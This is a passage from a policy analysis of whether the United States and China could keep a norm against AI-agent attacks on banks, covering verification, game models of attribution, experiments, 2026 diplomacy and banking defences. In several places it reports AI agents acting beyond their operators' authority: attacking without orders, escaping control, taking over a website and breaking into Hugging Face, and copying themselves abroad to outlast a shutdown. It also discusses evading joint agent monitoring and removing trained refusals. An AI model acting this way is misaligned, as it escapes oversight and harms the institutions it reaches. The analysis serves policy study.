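The first three would check whether a state has accurately and fully declared how it uses its chips. The others could also reveal a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such checks, although many of the technologies still need to be built or tested.

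Their study covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and leaves out smaller ones to avoid intruding on them. An attack on a bank could use far less computing. In AISI's hardest test, a typical takeover of the network cost $168. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that pays for 84 chip-hours. Two thousand chips running for two months would provide almost 3 million chip-hours, so even a thousand such attacks would use only about 3 percent of that project's computing.

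Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in guarantees, accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably escape their system. They suggest that inspectors randomly test one in every thousand finished devices for tampering. If a state slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. If it slipped in only eight, about the number of AI chips in a single server, the same formula gives a chance of less than 1 percent. Aarne and Petrie also warn that one compromised device might be enough to leak a powerful model, which the thief could then run outside the system.

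Whistleblowers might expose a small operation that the sensors would miss, but Baker and colleagues point out that this depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are. A unit that uses AI agents instead of a large team of hackers has fewer people who might talk.

Chip checks could still help states limit who develops the most capable models, but they wouldn't reveal what a small military unit tells a finished model to do.

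### Does the accused state help when asked?

The Carnegie draft's duty to respond to a victim's request partly avoids these difficulties, because outsiders can observe some of the response. Baker and colleagues mention a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where if a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, others may presume it has broken the rules. They add that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

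Suppose the clearing bank's government sends its rival the addresses of three servers and asks it to copy the disks and then disconnect the servers. By the next day, the victim can see whether the attack from those addresses has stopped. The disks might show who rented the servers, or contain the agent's instructions. If the agent had escaped from a private company without the rival government's knowledge, that government would have good reason to help.

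One answer wouldn't settle much, however. As an invented example, suppose the victim thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the rival government was behind the attack, and that an innocent government would refuse to help 20 percent of the time and a guilty one 60 percent. A refusal would then raise the victim's estimate to 50 percent, and cooperation would lower it to about 14 percent. The test works only if guilty governments refuse more often than innocent ones, so it would fail if the guilty learned to cooperate just as often.

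Governments could quite easily learn to fake cooperation with an investigation. Besides destroying evidence, a government that ran the attack could arrest a minor criminal who had once rented the same server. It could also ask the victim for more details, supposedly to help the police, and find out how much the investigators know. An AI agent would make the pretence easier because it could first copy itself to servers in a third country. The government could then meet a deadline for shutting down the original servers without losing the agent.

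Innocent governments can also fail the test. Some lack the skill to examine a server, and some may be using the same server for their own spying. A false flag could also send the request to the wrong country. If South Korea had asked Pyongyang for help in 2018 because of the North Korean internet addresses, it would very likely have received no useful answer, which would have made Pyongyang look guilty.

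A victim could improve the test by asking the accused state to preserve the disks before shutting anything down, and to let the victim's experts examine them. This would require the victim to reveal some of what it had found, and the accused to let foreigners inspect computers on its territory. Even then, the test would probably reveal more about a state's tolerance of criminal gangs than about its own secret attacks, because a government that planned an attack can prepare convincing disks in advance, while one that shields a gang has to either give up the gang or damage its own reputation.

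## When does restraint survive cheating, mistakes and false accusations?

Restraint survives when a government that secretly attacks a bank is much more likely to lose its rival's restraint than one that keeps its promise. Better detection and fewer false accusations both widen that gap. A small model of two governments can compare these two effects. Its numbers are only illustrative, so it can show which changes matter but not how likely a real norm is to hold.

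### A game between two governments

Suppose the United States and China have promised not to attack each other's banks. In each round, which could be a year, each country either keeps the promise or secretly attacks. As long as both keep it, both benefit from working banks and normal trade. A secret attack brings the attacker an extra gain, perhaps an advantage in a dispute over Taiwan. But the victim may work out who attacked and end its own restraint, and in this model neither country ever goes back to keeping the promise.

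The promise can also collapse in a round when neither government attacked. An outage may look like sabotage, or a third country may stage a false-flag attack. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* deals with nuclear weapons, but it describes two other causes that could also arise at a bank: a state may mistake spying for an attack, and malware may spread to systems that its makers never meant to reach.

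The model needs five quantities:

- c is what restraint is worth to a government in each round.
- g is the one-off gain from a secret attack.
- δ (delta) is how much a government values the next round compared with this one. At 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 9 today.
- p is the chance that the promise collapses in a round when the government attacks.
- q is the chance that it collapses in a round when the government complies.

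V stands for the total value of the promise to a government that always complies. The government receives c now, and with probability 1 − q it enters the next round with the promise intact:

V = c + δ(1 − q)V, so V = c / (1 − δ(1 − q))

A government that attacks once receives c + g now, but the promise then survives with a probability of only 1 − p. Complying pays at least as well if

δ(p − q)V ≥ g

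The left side is the future restraint a government expects to lose by attacking. The table shows the calculation for three cases, all with c = 10 and δ = 0.9.

| Case | g | p | q | V | Expected cost of attacking | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, good evidence | 6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 69.0 | 34.1 | Yes |
| Large gain, poor evidence | 12 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 3.2 | No |
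| Large gain, few false alarms | 12 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 69.0 | 15.5 | Yes |

When the gain from attacking is 12, cutting false alarms from 20 to 5 percent makes the promise hold again, even though a real attack still causes a collapse only 30 percent of the time. If false alarms stayed at 20 percent, improving detection by the same 15 points, from 30 to 45 percent, would raise the expected loss from attacking only to 8.0, still below the gain. Detection would have to reach about 57 percent for the promise to hold.

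False alarms do so much harm because they weaken restraint in two ways. A government that may be blamed anyway has less reason to comply. The promise also ends sooner, so a government that cheats has less future restraint to lose. If both governments always comply, the promise lasts 20 rounds on average when q is 5 percent, but only five when q is 20 percent.

Reducing false alarms can't fully replace detection, though. Even with no false alarms, a real attack would have to cause a collapse about 13 percent of the time to deter a government that stood to gain 12.

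AI agents could make these problems worse, since they make attacks cheaper, show fewer of the habits that identify attackers, and sometimes attack without orders. Nagaraj and Lee add that defenders must keep improving detection just to match attackers' AI. A promise that held in its first year could therefore fail later even if nobody's intentions changed.

### What the game leaves out

The biggest omission is forgiveness. Suppose a collapse suspends the promise for three rounds instead of ending it. With a small gain from attacking and good evidence, the expected loss from attacking falls from 34.1 to 12.0, which is still twice the gain. The value of the promise rises from 69 to 89 because a mistake no longer ends it permanently. But with a large gain and few false alarms, the same forgiveness cuts the expected loss from 15.5 to 5.4, and the promise fails. Governments can therefore forgive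 quickly without undermining the promise only when the gain from attacking is small.

The two governments may also have unequal stakes, and the promise has to be worth keeping for both. Even when the gain from attacking is small and the evidence is good, a state would attack if it valued restraint at less than about 1.8 per round, instead of 10. North Korea probably values restraint that little.

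War can change how much leaders care about the future. If δ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in the same case, the loss from attacking falls to 5.2, just below the gain of 6. So a promise that looked very safe in peacetime could fail even if the evidence and the gain stayed the same.

Finally, the model assumes that governments know p and q. In reality they have to guess, and a government that overestimates its hackers' stealth may attack when knowing the true odds would have deterred it.

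### When several countries could have done it

Real victims have more than one suspect, so Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled one defender facing any number of possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees an imperfect signal, such as the code or servers used, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It benefits from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who is guilty.

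They proved that the game has a single equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, if North Korea attacks more often, the defender suspects North Korea more after every incident and suspects everyone else less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often too. Whether a promise between Washington and Beijing holds therefore depends partly on how often other countries attack.

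Baliga and colleagues proved that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in their model, partly because the defender can trust the remaining alarms more and so is more willing to retaliate. In the repeated game, false alarms did their damage by destroying an agreement. This model has no agreement, so reducing false alarms helps even without one.

Better attribution can also lead to more attacks. In one of their examples, a single attacker has an opportunity to strike in every round. A real attack sets off an alarm 75 percent of the time, and a false alarm occurs in 25 percent of quiet rounds. The attacker strikes in a quarter of rounds. Then the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. When an alarm comes without the code, the defender now has more reason to think it is false, and retaliates less often. In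 response, the attacker raises its rate of attack from a quarter of rounds to a third.

This matters for banks because an agent that writes new code for every target may leave no such signature. If investigators come to expect one, they might hesitate over a real attack that lacks it.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an article for policymakers by the same three economists and political scientists, recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and forbearance when it isn't. Their formal results support announcing such a policy in advance. A defender that can commit to a policy should retaliate more after some signals than it would otherwise want to, but possibly less after ambiguous ones.

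Another result is harder to apply to banks. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked may use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used the stronger one. The model leaves out escalation after the first retaliation and assumes that the defender always gains something by punishing a culprit it is sure of. But a government whose own banks would suffer from a financial war may prefer to do nothing.

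### When an accusation costs more than silence

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models that reluctance. An attacker decides whether to strike, and its victim then decides whether to blame it. The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, through a counterattack or damage to its reputation. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming an attacker that isn't makes the victim look weak, but staying silent hurts it too, especially if the public is angry.

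A victim that doesn't know should make the accusation if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is higher than

(cost of a failed accusation − cost of silence) / (gain from a successful accusation + cost of a failed accusation)

For example, if the victim loses 8 from a failed accusation, loses 2 by staying silent and gains 4 from a successful accusation, it should accuse when the chance of success is above 50 percent. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 5, the threshold drops to 25 percent. After a bank failure, voters would probably be angry enough to make a government accuse someone on much weaker grounds than it normally would.

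Edwards and colleagues proved that an invulnerable attacker should always attack, however good the victim's attribution is. Peace is therefore stable only if both sides are vulnerable. The shared losses from a banking crisis make the United States and China vulnerable to each other, but attribution alone would do little to restrain a state that has almost nothing to lose.

They also found that a large gap between two rivals' ability to attribute attacks is dangerous. A country that can't tell who is attacking it, and doubts that blame would hurt the attacker, will probably become a victim and may decide to strike first. They expect more stability if both sides get better at attribution. This is worrying if AI leaves reliable attribution mainly to governments with large spy agencies.

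A third party or an accident can start a conflict in this model too. If the victim wrongly blames its rival, the rival suffers an unprovoked blow and has to make the same calculation. But the formal game only covers blame that follows a real attack by the accused, and it doesn't estimate how often mistakes happen. The real-world evidence for the model is also weak, because the researchers explain past cases, such as Syria's silence after Israel bombed its nuclear facility, by choosing plausible costs afterwards, and almost any decision would fit some set of costs.

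### How people respond in experiments

Both the repeated game and the attribution models assume that a victim responds in a calculated way. Surveys suggest that the public is more cautious about retaliating for cyberattacks than for other attacks. In an article for Good Authority shortly before the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans. Each participant read about a cyberattack, a conventional air attack or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure. When a cyberattack killed thousands, 42 percent supported airstrikes in response, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one.

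The cause of that difference is uncertain. Kreps and Schneider suggested that people may struggle to imagine a deadly cyberattack, or may doubt that anyone can identify the culprit. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses, so a simple lack of fear is a less convincing explanation.

Participants in other studies were cautious too. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reported on war games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 percent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred offensive options that would escalate the conflict. In the war games, players representing Beijing's leaders tended to wait and gather intelligence.

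Financial losses can still make people want to retaliate. In Leal and Musgrave's experiment (*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, 2023), Americans supported retaliating in kind against cyberattacks. *Ladder theory part II* (The World, 2022) reports that participants thought billions of dollars in economic damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. A large attack on a bank would therefore probably create pressure to retaliate because of the financial damage, not because people regard banks as off limits.

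Denial may protect an attacker less than it hopes. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that retaliation is more likely but milder when the attacking state can deny the attack. In the repeated game, a mild response might not end the promise, so it would work somewhat like forgiveness. The attacker could also learn that it can bear the retaliation.

These results suggest that the public wouldn't force a government to abandon a financial norm after every suspicious outage, but might not punish a real breach very hard either. Most of the participants were American, so the results are a poor guide to public opinion in China. Leaders with secret intelligence may also decide differently from survey respondents.

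The largest war game is more worrying. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equal rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could cut the rival's control over its nuclear forces. Some learned that the rival had the same weapon to use against them. Other teams were in both situations or neither.

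In a milder first crisis, 45 percent of the teams that had the weapon and no matching weakness used it. Teams with the same weakness used it about half as often, which is consistent with the self-interest argument. But in a second crisis, after the rival had invaded, 82 percent of the teams without the weakness and 92 percent of the teams with it used the weapon. Shared vulnerability no longer restrained the vulnerable teams, and many of them even felt pressure to strike because of it.

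The players also trusted the weapon too much. Schneider and colleagues described the weapon and the weakness in equally uncertain terms, yet players tended to emphasise the weapon and play down the weakness. In the second crisis, just over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Players often chose it because they thought it was covert and less likely to escalate the crisis.

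A state has much more reason to disable an enemy's nuclear forces than its banks, so the game probably exaggerates the temptation to break a financial norm. But its lesson about confidence should still apply. If leaders think an AI agent can corrupt a ledger secretly, they will act on that belief, and may learn only after attacking that exposure was more likely than they thought.

### Do states need to write the limit down?

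In their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states can work out limits on their operations without promising anything. In their view, connected networks keep states in constant contact, so a state can't stay secure by threatening retaliation and waiting. It has to operate against its rivals every day, and through that contest each side gradually learns which operations the other will tolerate.

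The theory fits much of the record. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* reports that Fischerkeller and Harknett count only two observable cyber operations as escalatory: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and a 2014 attack on a German steel mill. The online security magazine War on the Rocks likewise describes a mix of deterrence and unspoken bargaining that has kept rivals below a certain threshold.

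*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) gives a way to test such claims. A situation is stable if a disturbance sets off forces that push it back to where it was, which engineers call negative feedback. With positive feedback, each disturbance leads to a larger one. For example, the feedback would be negative if an attack on a bank led both sides to withdraw their hackers from payment systems, and positive if both sides rushed to gain more access before losing what they had.

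Unspoken limits are weaker in finance because rivals learn them from practice, and no major power is known to have tested another's response to a falsified ledger. Constant operations inside foreign networks also create more chances for false alarms. Dubber and Lazar criticise writers in this tradition for treating AI as a natural development of the existing contest and paying little attention to large-scale failures.

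Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis put more weight on building norms deliberately. In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), they treat a norm as still developing after states agree on a text. The norm's supporters can offer rewards or threaten penalties, persuade others that the rule is right, or draw them into a group whose members follow it. If persuasion worked, an official might stop thinking of a foreign ledger as a possible target. In the repeated game, this would lower g, because the official would see less value in a successful attack.

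In the nuclear war game, no team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and teams used them in only 9 percent of games in the second, when players knew that the rival was considering a first strike. But by then, most teams that had the cyber weapon were willing to use it against nuclear systems. This suggests that a taboo can be strong without spreading to related attacks, so a taboo against ruining banks probably wouldn't automatically cover AI agents either.

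In *Cybersecurity Treaties: A Skeptical View* (2011), the American law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that agreement was worth pursuing. He argued that the major powers want different things, that the United States would have to accept deep limits on its own operations to get anything in return, and that nobody could verify compliance. A narrow rule for banks partly answers the first two objections, because rival powers need working banks and the rule would leave espionage alone. It doesn't answer the third, which in the repeated game is the concern that p would be too close to q.

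A written promise might still improve on an unspoken limit, even if it didn't help detect breaches. If two governments have agreed that copying data isn't a breach but changing balances is, they are less likely to end their restraint over a misunderstood spying operation. That would lower q, and judging by the repeated game, even a modest reduction could matter.

### Making the promise believable

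A government also has to convince its rival that it means to comply. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the harder problem of how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first to prevent it. A threat to banks is much smaller, but several of their ideas also apply here.

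One way to make a promise credible is to "tie hands", which means ensuring that leaders would suffer for breaking it. A president could publicly pledge not to attack foreign ledgers, and would then risk embarrassment by breaking the pledge. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the deception helped the country. A secret attack would also embarrass the president only if someone exposed it, so a pledge is weakest when attacks are hard to attribute.

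Simply spending money to show good faith wouldn't work well either. If the cost is the same whether or not a government later cheats, one that plans to cheat may be just as willing to pay it.

Patell and Guest expect more from costs that a government recovers by complying, such as money held in escrow. But a deposit can be dangerous in the repeated game if each government loses it when the promise collapses, whether or not that government attacked. When the gain from attacking is large and the evidence is poor, a deposit of 50 raises the expected cost of attacking only from 3.2 to 5, far below the gain of 12. With any larger deposit, a government that complies expects to lose more through false alarms than it gains from restraint.

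A deposit works much better when false alarms are rare. A deposit of only 20 then raises the cost of attacking from 15.5 to 19, while the promise's value to a complying government falls only from 69 to 62. Heavy penalties are therefore useful only after governments have become good at avoiding false accusations.

A government could go further and give up the ability to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For AI, they suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. A military could similarly train its hacking agents to refuse to alter bank records. But training sometimes fails, and anyone who holds the model can easily remove its refusals, so a rival would have little reason to feel reassured. The training might still prevent some accidents.

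Giving up a hacking tool is easier to prove because, according to War on the Rocks, such tools often lose their value once a state reveals them. If the United States told a software supplier about a flaw it had found in a widely used payment program, Chinese banks could install the fix and confirm that it closed one way in. This would prove only a little, since Washington might be keeping better flaws for itself, but the banks would be safer even if Beijing didn't believe its promise of restraint.

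Any such promise also has to survive new technology and new leaders. A government may sincerely promise not to attack when the gain is 6, and its successor may face a gain of 12. Patell and Guest think this problem is severe if one country becomes so powerful that others can no longer punish it. An attack on a bank wouldn't give anyone that kind of power. The victim could still retaliate, and the attacker would still need to trade and borrow, so fairly ordinary penalties might be enough to keep a promise about banks believable.

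## Which institutions could carry the norm, and what have they agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about dangerous incidents, but neither has promised not to attack the other's banks. The United States also argued against any new AI rules at the G20 during part of 2026. No existing institution combines the right members, an understanding of payment systems and the ability to punish a powerful violator, so banks would have to provide much of the protection themselves.

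### What the two governments agreed in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, partly to keep powerful models away from non-state attackers, who threaten both countries. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

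The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations in New York. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the result.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces statements from the White House and China's State Council. The White House wrote that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The State Council used nearly the same sentences but wrote "AI" throughout. Yet the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,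 2026). Since the two governments give different accounts of what to call the technology, they may also disagree later about what they meant by an "incident".

The next round was due in November. On the 10th, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical conversations but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments still hadn't given a date. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government is known to have announced a separate session since then, so the round may have been postponed, taken place without an announcement or become part of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

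That meeting produced the understanding about human involvement in military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could mean almost anything. Bessent gave the fullest account of the military understanding, but he described it in two ways in one interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly cover a secret attack on a clearing bank.

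According to a Caixin headline, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control at all times. This wording is broader still and doesn't mention the military. No joint text is known. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### A warning line without a threshold

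The incident channel is the most useful of these agreements for banks, because a quick explanation could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public texts don't define an incident, name the officials who would answer, or set out what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

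The incidents of the past year show how much depends on the threshold for reporting. This spring, OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a noticeboard for other agents, according to ThePrint. Few governments would urgently alert a foreign minister about that. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious, and one at a clearing bank would be more serious still, even if the agent had changed nothing. A workable threshold for finance might be any unauthorised access by an agent to a foreign payment system, even if it did no damage. Intelligence agencies would object because they would have to report their own spying.

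A narrower version would cover only agents that have escaped their operators' control. It would be easier to accept, and it matches the channel Bessent described, in which each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But the victim at the clearing bank would then be waiting for a call that a guilty government has no reason to make. The channel should therefore also let a victim ask questions and expect an answer within a few hours.

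Even an honest government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took about six days to notice what its agents had done at Hugging Face. Unless developers have to report such incidents quickly to their own governments, those governments could have nothing to send through the channel during the days when the victim most needs an explanation.

Staffing also matters. At the previous official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw those talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap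 for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the dialogue didn't outlast the Biden administration. A clearer result from 2024 came in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Economic officials are running the new talks, perhaps only because of who gets on with whom. This suits a norm for banks, because Bessent and He know what would happen if dollar payments stopped. But such officials rarely command hackers, which was one of the problems with the G20 proposal in 2017. A Treasury official who receives a warning at midnight would have to find someone in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency who knows whether the AI agent is American and can stop it. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set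 up a new AI safety* (2026). Connecting that military channel to the one between economic officials would help more than creating a third channel.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused the call. China has often withheld military contact when it is angry, which is when American officials want it most. A channel that both sides use every week for minor incidents might survive a crisis better than one they save for emergencies, because refusing a routine call would be more noticeable.

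### Who else could carry it?

| Carrier | Who belongs | What it knows | What it can do to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Two governments | Trade and finance, and AI through technical staff | Tariffs and sanctions, outside the channel itself |
| G20 and Financial Stability Board | Large economies, including Russia but not Iran, Israel or North Korea | Banks and the links between them | Nothing directly, though members could act together |
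| UN Global Mechanism | Every UN member | Diplomacy and international law | Nothing directly, and major powers can veto UN sanctions |
| Central banks | Most countries, with Russia partly excluded | Payment records and settlement | Close accounts, usually on a government's orders |
| AI developers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | What their users ask hosted models to do | Close a user's account within minutes |

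The bilateral channel between the United States and China includes the two governments with the most to lose from a financial war, and each already has ways to hurt the other economically. They could also use their trade talks to penalize violations. The two countries have been negotiating tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods from each side, and either could make its cuts conditional on the other not attacking its banks. Unlike most sanctions, the cuts would be a benefit that each side keeps for as long as it complies.

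The same link makes the channel fragile. The leaders' tariff truce runs only into January, and a dispute over soybeans or chips could end the AI talks too. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese users rent abroad. Afterwards Bessent said America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The talks survived that week, which is mildly encouraging, but neither government tried to keep AI separate from the rivalry.

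An agreement between the two countries also wouldn't bind the states that have done most of the damage so far. North Korea, Iran and Israel are outside both the channel and the G20. The UN includes all three, but its new forum works by consensus, and each major power can veto sanctions in the Security Council. The UN is better suited to spreading a rule that rivals have already accepted, as the G20 did with the ban on commercial spying in 2015.

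### The American campaign against AI rules

The G20 would be a natural place to repeat that sequence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at its leaders' summit, which the United States will host in Miami in mid-December. But at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 September, American officials urged the others to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) that Washington would also press members not to create new oversight bodies before the Miami summit.

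The ministers moved partway towards the American position. Their closing statement warned against excessively strict rules for emerging technologies, as RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี* reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took a similar line on China, writing after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

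In principle, a promise not to attack banks needn't conflict with any of this. It would restrict what armies and intelligence agencies do to foreign ledgers but leave companies free to build and sell whatever they like, so Washington could support it without accepting a new regulator. A draft about "autonomous agents" would sound like AI regulation and would probably go to the officials who are campaigning against it. Finance ministers could take up the draft if it instead protected the integrity of financial records against any kind of attack. That wording is also preferable because a rule based on the target is easier to apply after an attack.

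The Financial Stability Board could then do the technical work, such as listing the systems whose failure would spread across borders. It is already concerned about AI, and both rivals are members. But it can't give governments orders, and its caution in 2018 about even the term "cyber attack" suggests it would avoid judging who had broken the rule.

### What central banks and developers could enforce

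Central banks can tell whether a settlement record is false, which no other institution that could carry the norm can do. Two of them could help each other prove it without revealing any balances. Each evening the Federal Reserve could compute a digital fingerprint of its settlement ledger, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single figure, and send only the code to the People's Bank of China, which could do the same in return. After an attack, either bank could show that a copy of the ledger was the one it held before, and its rival couldn't plausibly call the copy a forgery. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed the ledger since that evening, but it wouldn't reveal a false entry made earlier that day or identify the attacker.

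Central banks are a poor choice as judges or enforcers. China's central bank answers to the government, and the Federal Reserve could hardly freeze Chinese reserves on its own. Russia is also only partly included in central bank cooperation, because the Bank for International Settlements, through which central banks cooperate, suspended Russia's access in 2022.

AI developers can act much faster than any of these bodies. When Anthropic discovered the Chinese spying campaign in 2025, it banned the accounts involved as it found them. Breaking the terms of service was sufficient grounds, so Anthropic didn't need to prove that Beijing had given the orders. A developer can likewise close the account of a user who asks a hosted model to rewrite balances at a foreign bank.

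Cutting off access to a model works best against gangs and weak states, which depend on other people's models. It does little against a government with its own model or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight one. A developer would also find it hard to cut off its own government's intelligence agency, which may be a large customer with a classified contract. If an American company exempted its own government, China would notice that the company was enforcing the norm against everyone except the United States. A Chinese company that exempted its government would create the same problem. Developers could reduce this problem by applying one published rule to every customer, but neither country's military would be likely to accept such a rule for its most secret work.

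### Four proposals and their weak points

Rosen and Kraprayoon suggest that the United States and China ban autonomous attacks on a list of critical infrastructure. A list would improve on the UN's norm, which lets each government decide what is critical. It would protect finance only if it named banks and payment systems. Biden's list of 16 sectors shows the risk of letting such a list grow. The ban would also share a weakness with any rule about how an attack is carried out, because a victim could rarely prove that the attack was autonomous.

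Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, proposes that the two countries jointly monitor AI agents in real time. If it worked, the monitors could stop an agent heading for a payment system before anyone had to work out whose it was, which the other proposals don't address. This might be feasible for commercial agents. Joint monitors could perhaps have spotted OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face sooner than the company did. But a spy agency would not send its AI agents through a system that its main rival can watch, and it could run them on a few rented chips instead. The monitoring system would also be a valuable target, since anyone who broke into it could see what both countries' agents were doing.

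The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asks for less. It wants states to affirm that their existing infrastructure norms cover AI agents, which requires no inspectors or new institution. The main effect would be that a government that had signed such a statement could no longer argue that the norms were only about human hackers. One criticism is that a reaffirmation adds no penalty, and Russia's hackers attacked Ukraine's grid within months of the original norms. Even this step has met resistance at the UN, where the United States opposed discussing AI threats in detail.

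Chinese experts seem to favour similarly small steps. One called a sweeping framework "unrealistic", according to aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*, and recommended focusing on narrow areas of shared risk, with channels for AI incidents and joint or parallel exercises. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warns that either side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If those views reflect official thinking, Beijing may be more willing to agree on how to handle accidents than on limits for its own hackers.

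Dubber and Lazar expect diplomacy to fail. They would put more effort into containing military agents, defending networks with AI and ensuring that essential services can run without computers. Their pessimism fits the record of cyber pledges fairly well. But the choice between diplomacy and defence is less stark for banks than for many other targets, because the US and China already have a financial reason for restraint, and a rule could add to it with little downside. Defences have also failed, as when Bank Sepah's backup site was corrupted.

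### Defences that need nobody's promise

The lesson from Sepah is that a backup must be out of the intruder's reach. A second data centre that copies every change within seconds protects a bank from a fire, but it also copies false balances. American banks developed a standard called Sheltered Harbor for this reason. Each night a participating bank stores an encrypted copy of its customers' account data in a vault that is cut off from its network and that nobody can alter, so the balances survive if the bank's systems fail.

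A nightly copy works well after a sudden attack but much less well after a slow one. If an agent has falsified balances for three weeks, the last clean copy is three weeks old, and the bank must rebuild every transaction since then from payment messages and other banks' records. At the Iranian bank's rate of over 30 million transactions a day, that is more than 600 million. Banks would need to keep clean copies for months and store the payment messages separately, so that an intruder couldn't alter both.

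Manual fallback is slower but hard to hack. On 20 October 2014 a technical fault stopped the Bank of England's settlement system for most of a day. Staff processed the most important payments by hand, and the Bank kept the system open into the evening to finish the rest. It decided not to use its emergency system, which was run by Swift. Operators often hesitate like this because switching to a rarely used backup brings its own risks. A bank that has never practised the switch may not dare to make it during an attack.

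Exercises address that fear. The G7 is already planning its own, and the United States and China could start with parallel ones. Each country would work through the same scenario at home and compare only procedures with the other, so neither would have to reveal how its networks are defended. The scenario might be that a payment system goes down at 2 p.m. and the evidence points to a server in the other country. Each side would write down whom it would call, what it would ask and how long it would wait before accusing anyone. The two countries might discover, before a real crisis, that the American team expected an answer within an hour and the Chinese team needed a day to get permission to reply.

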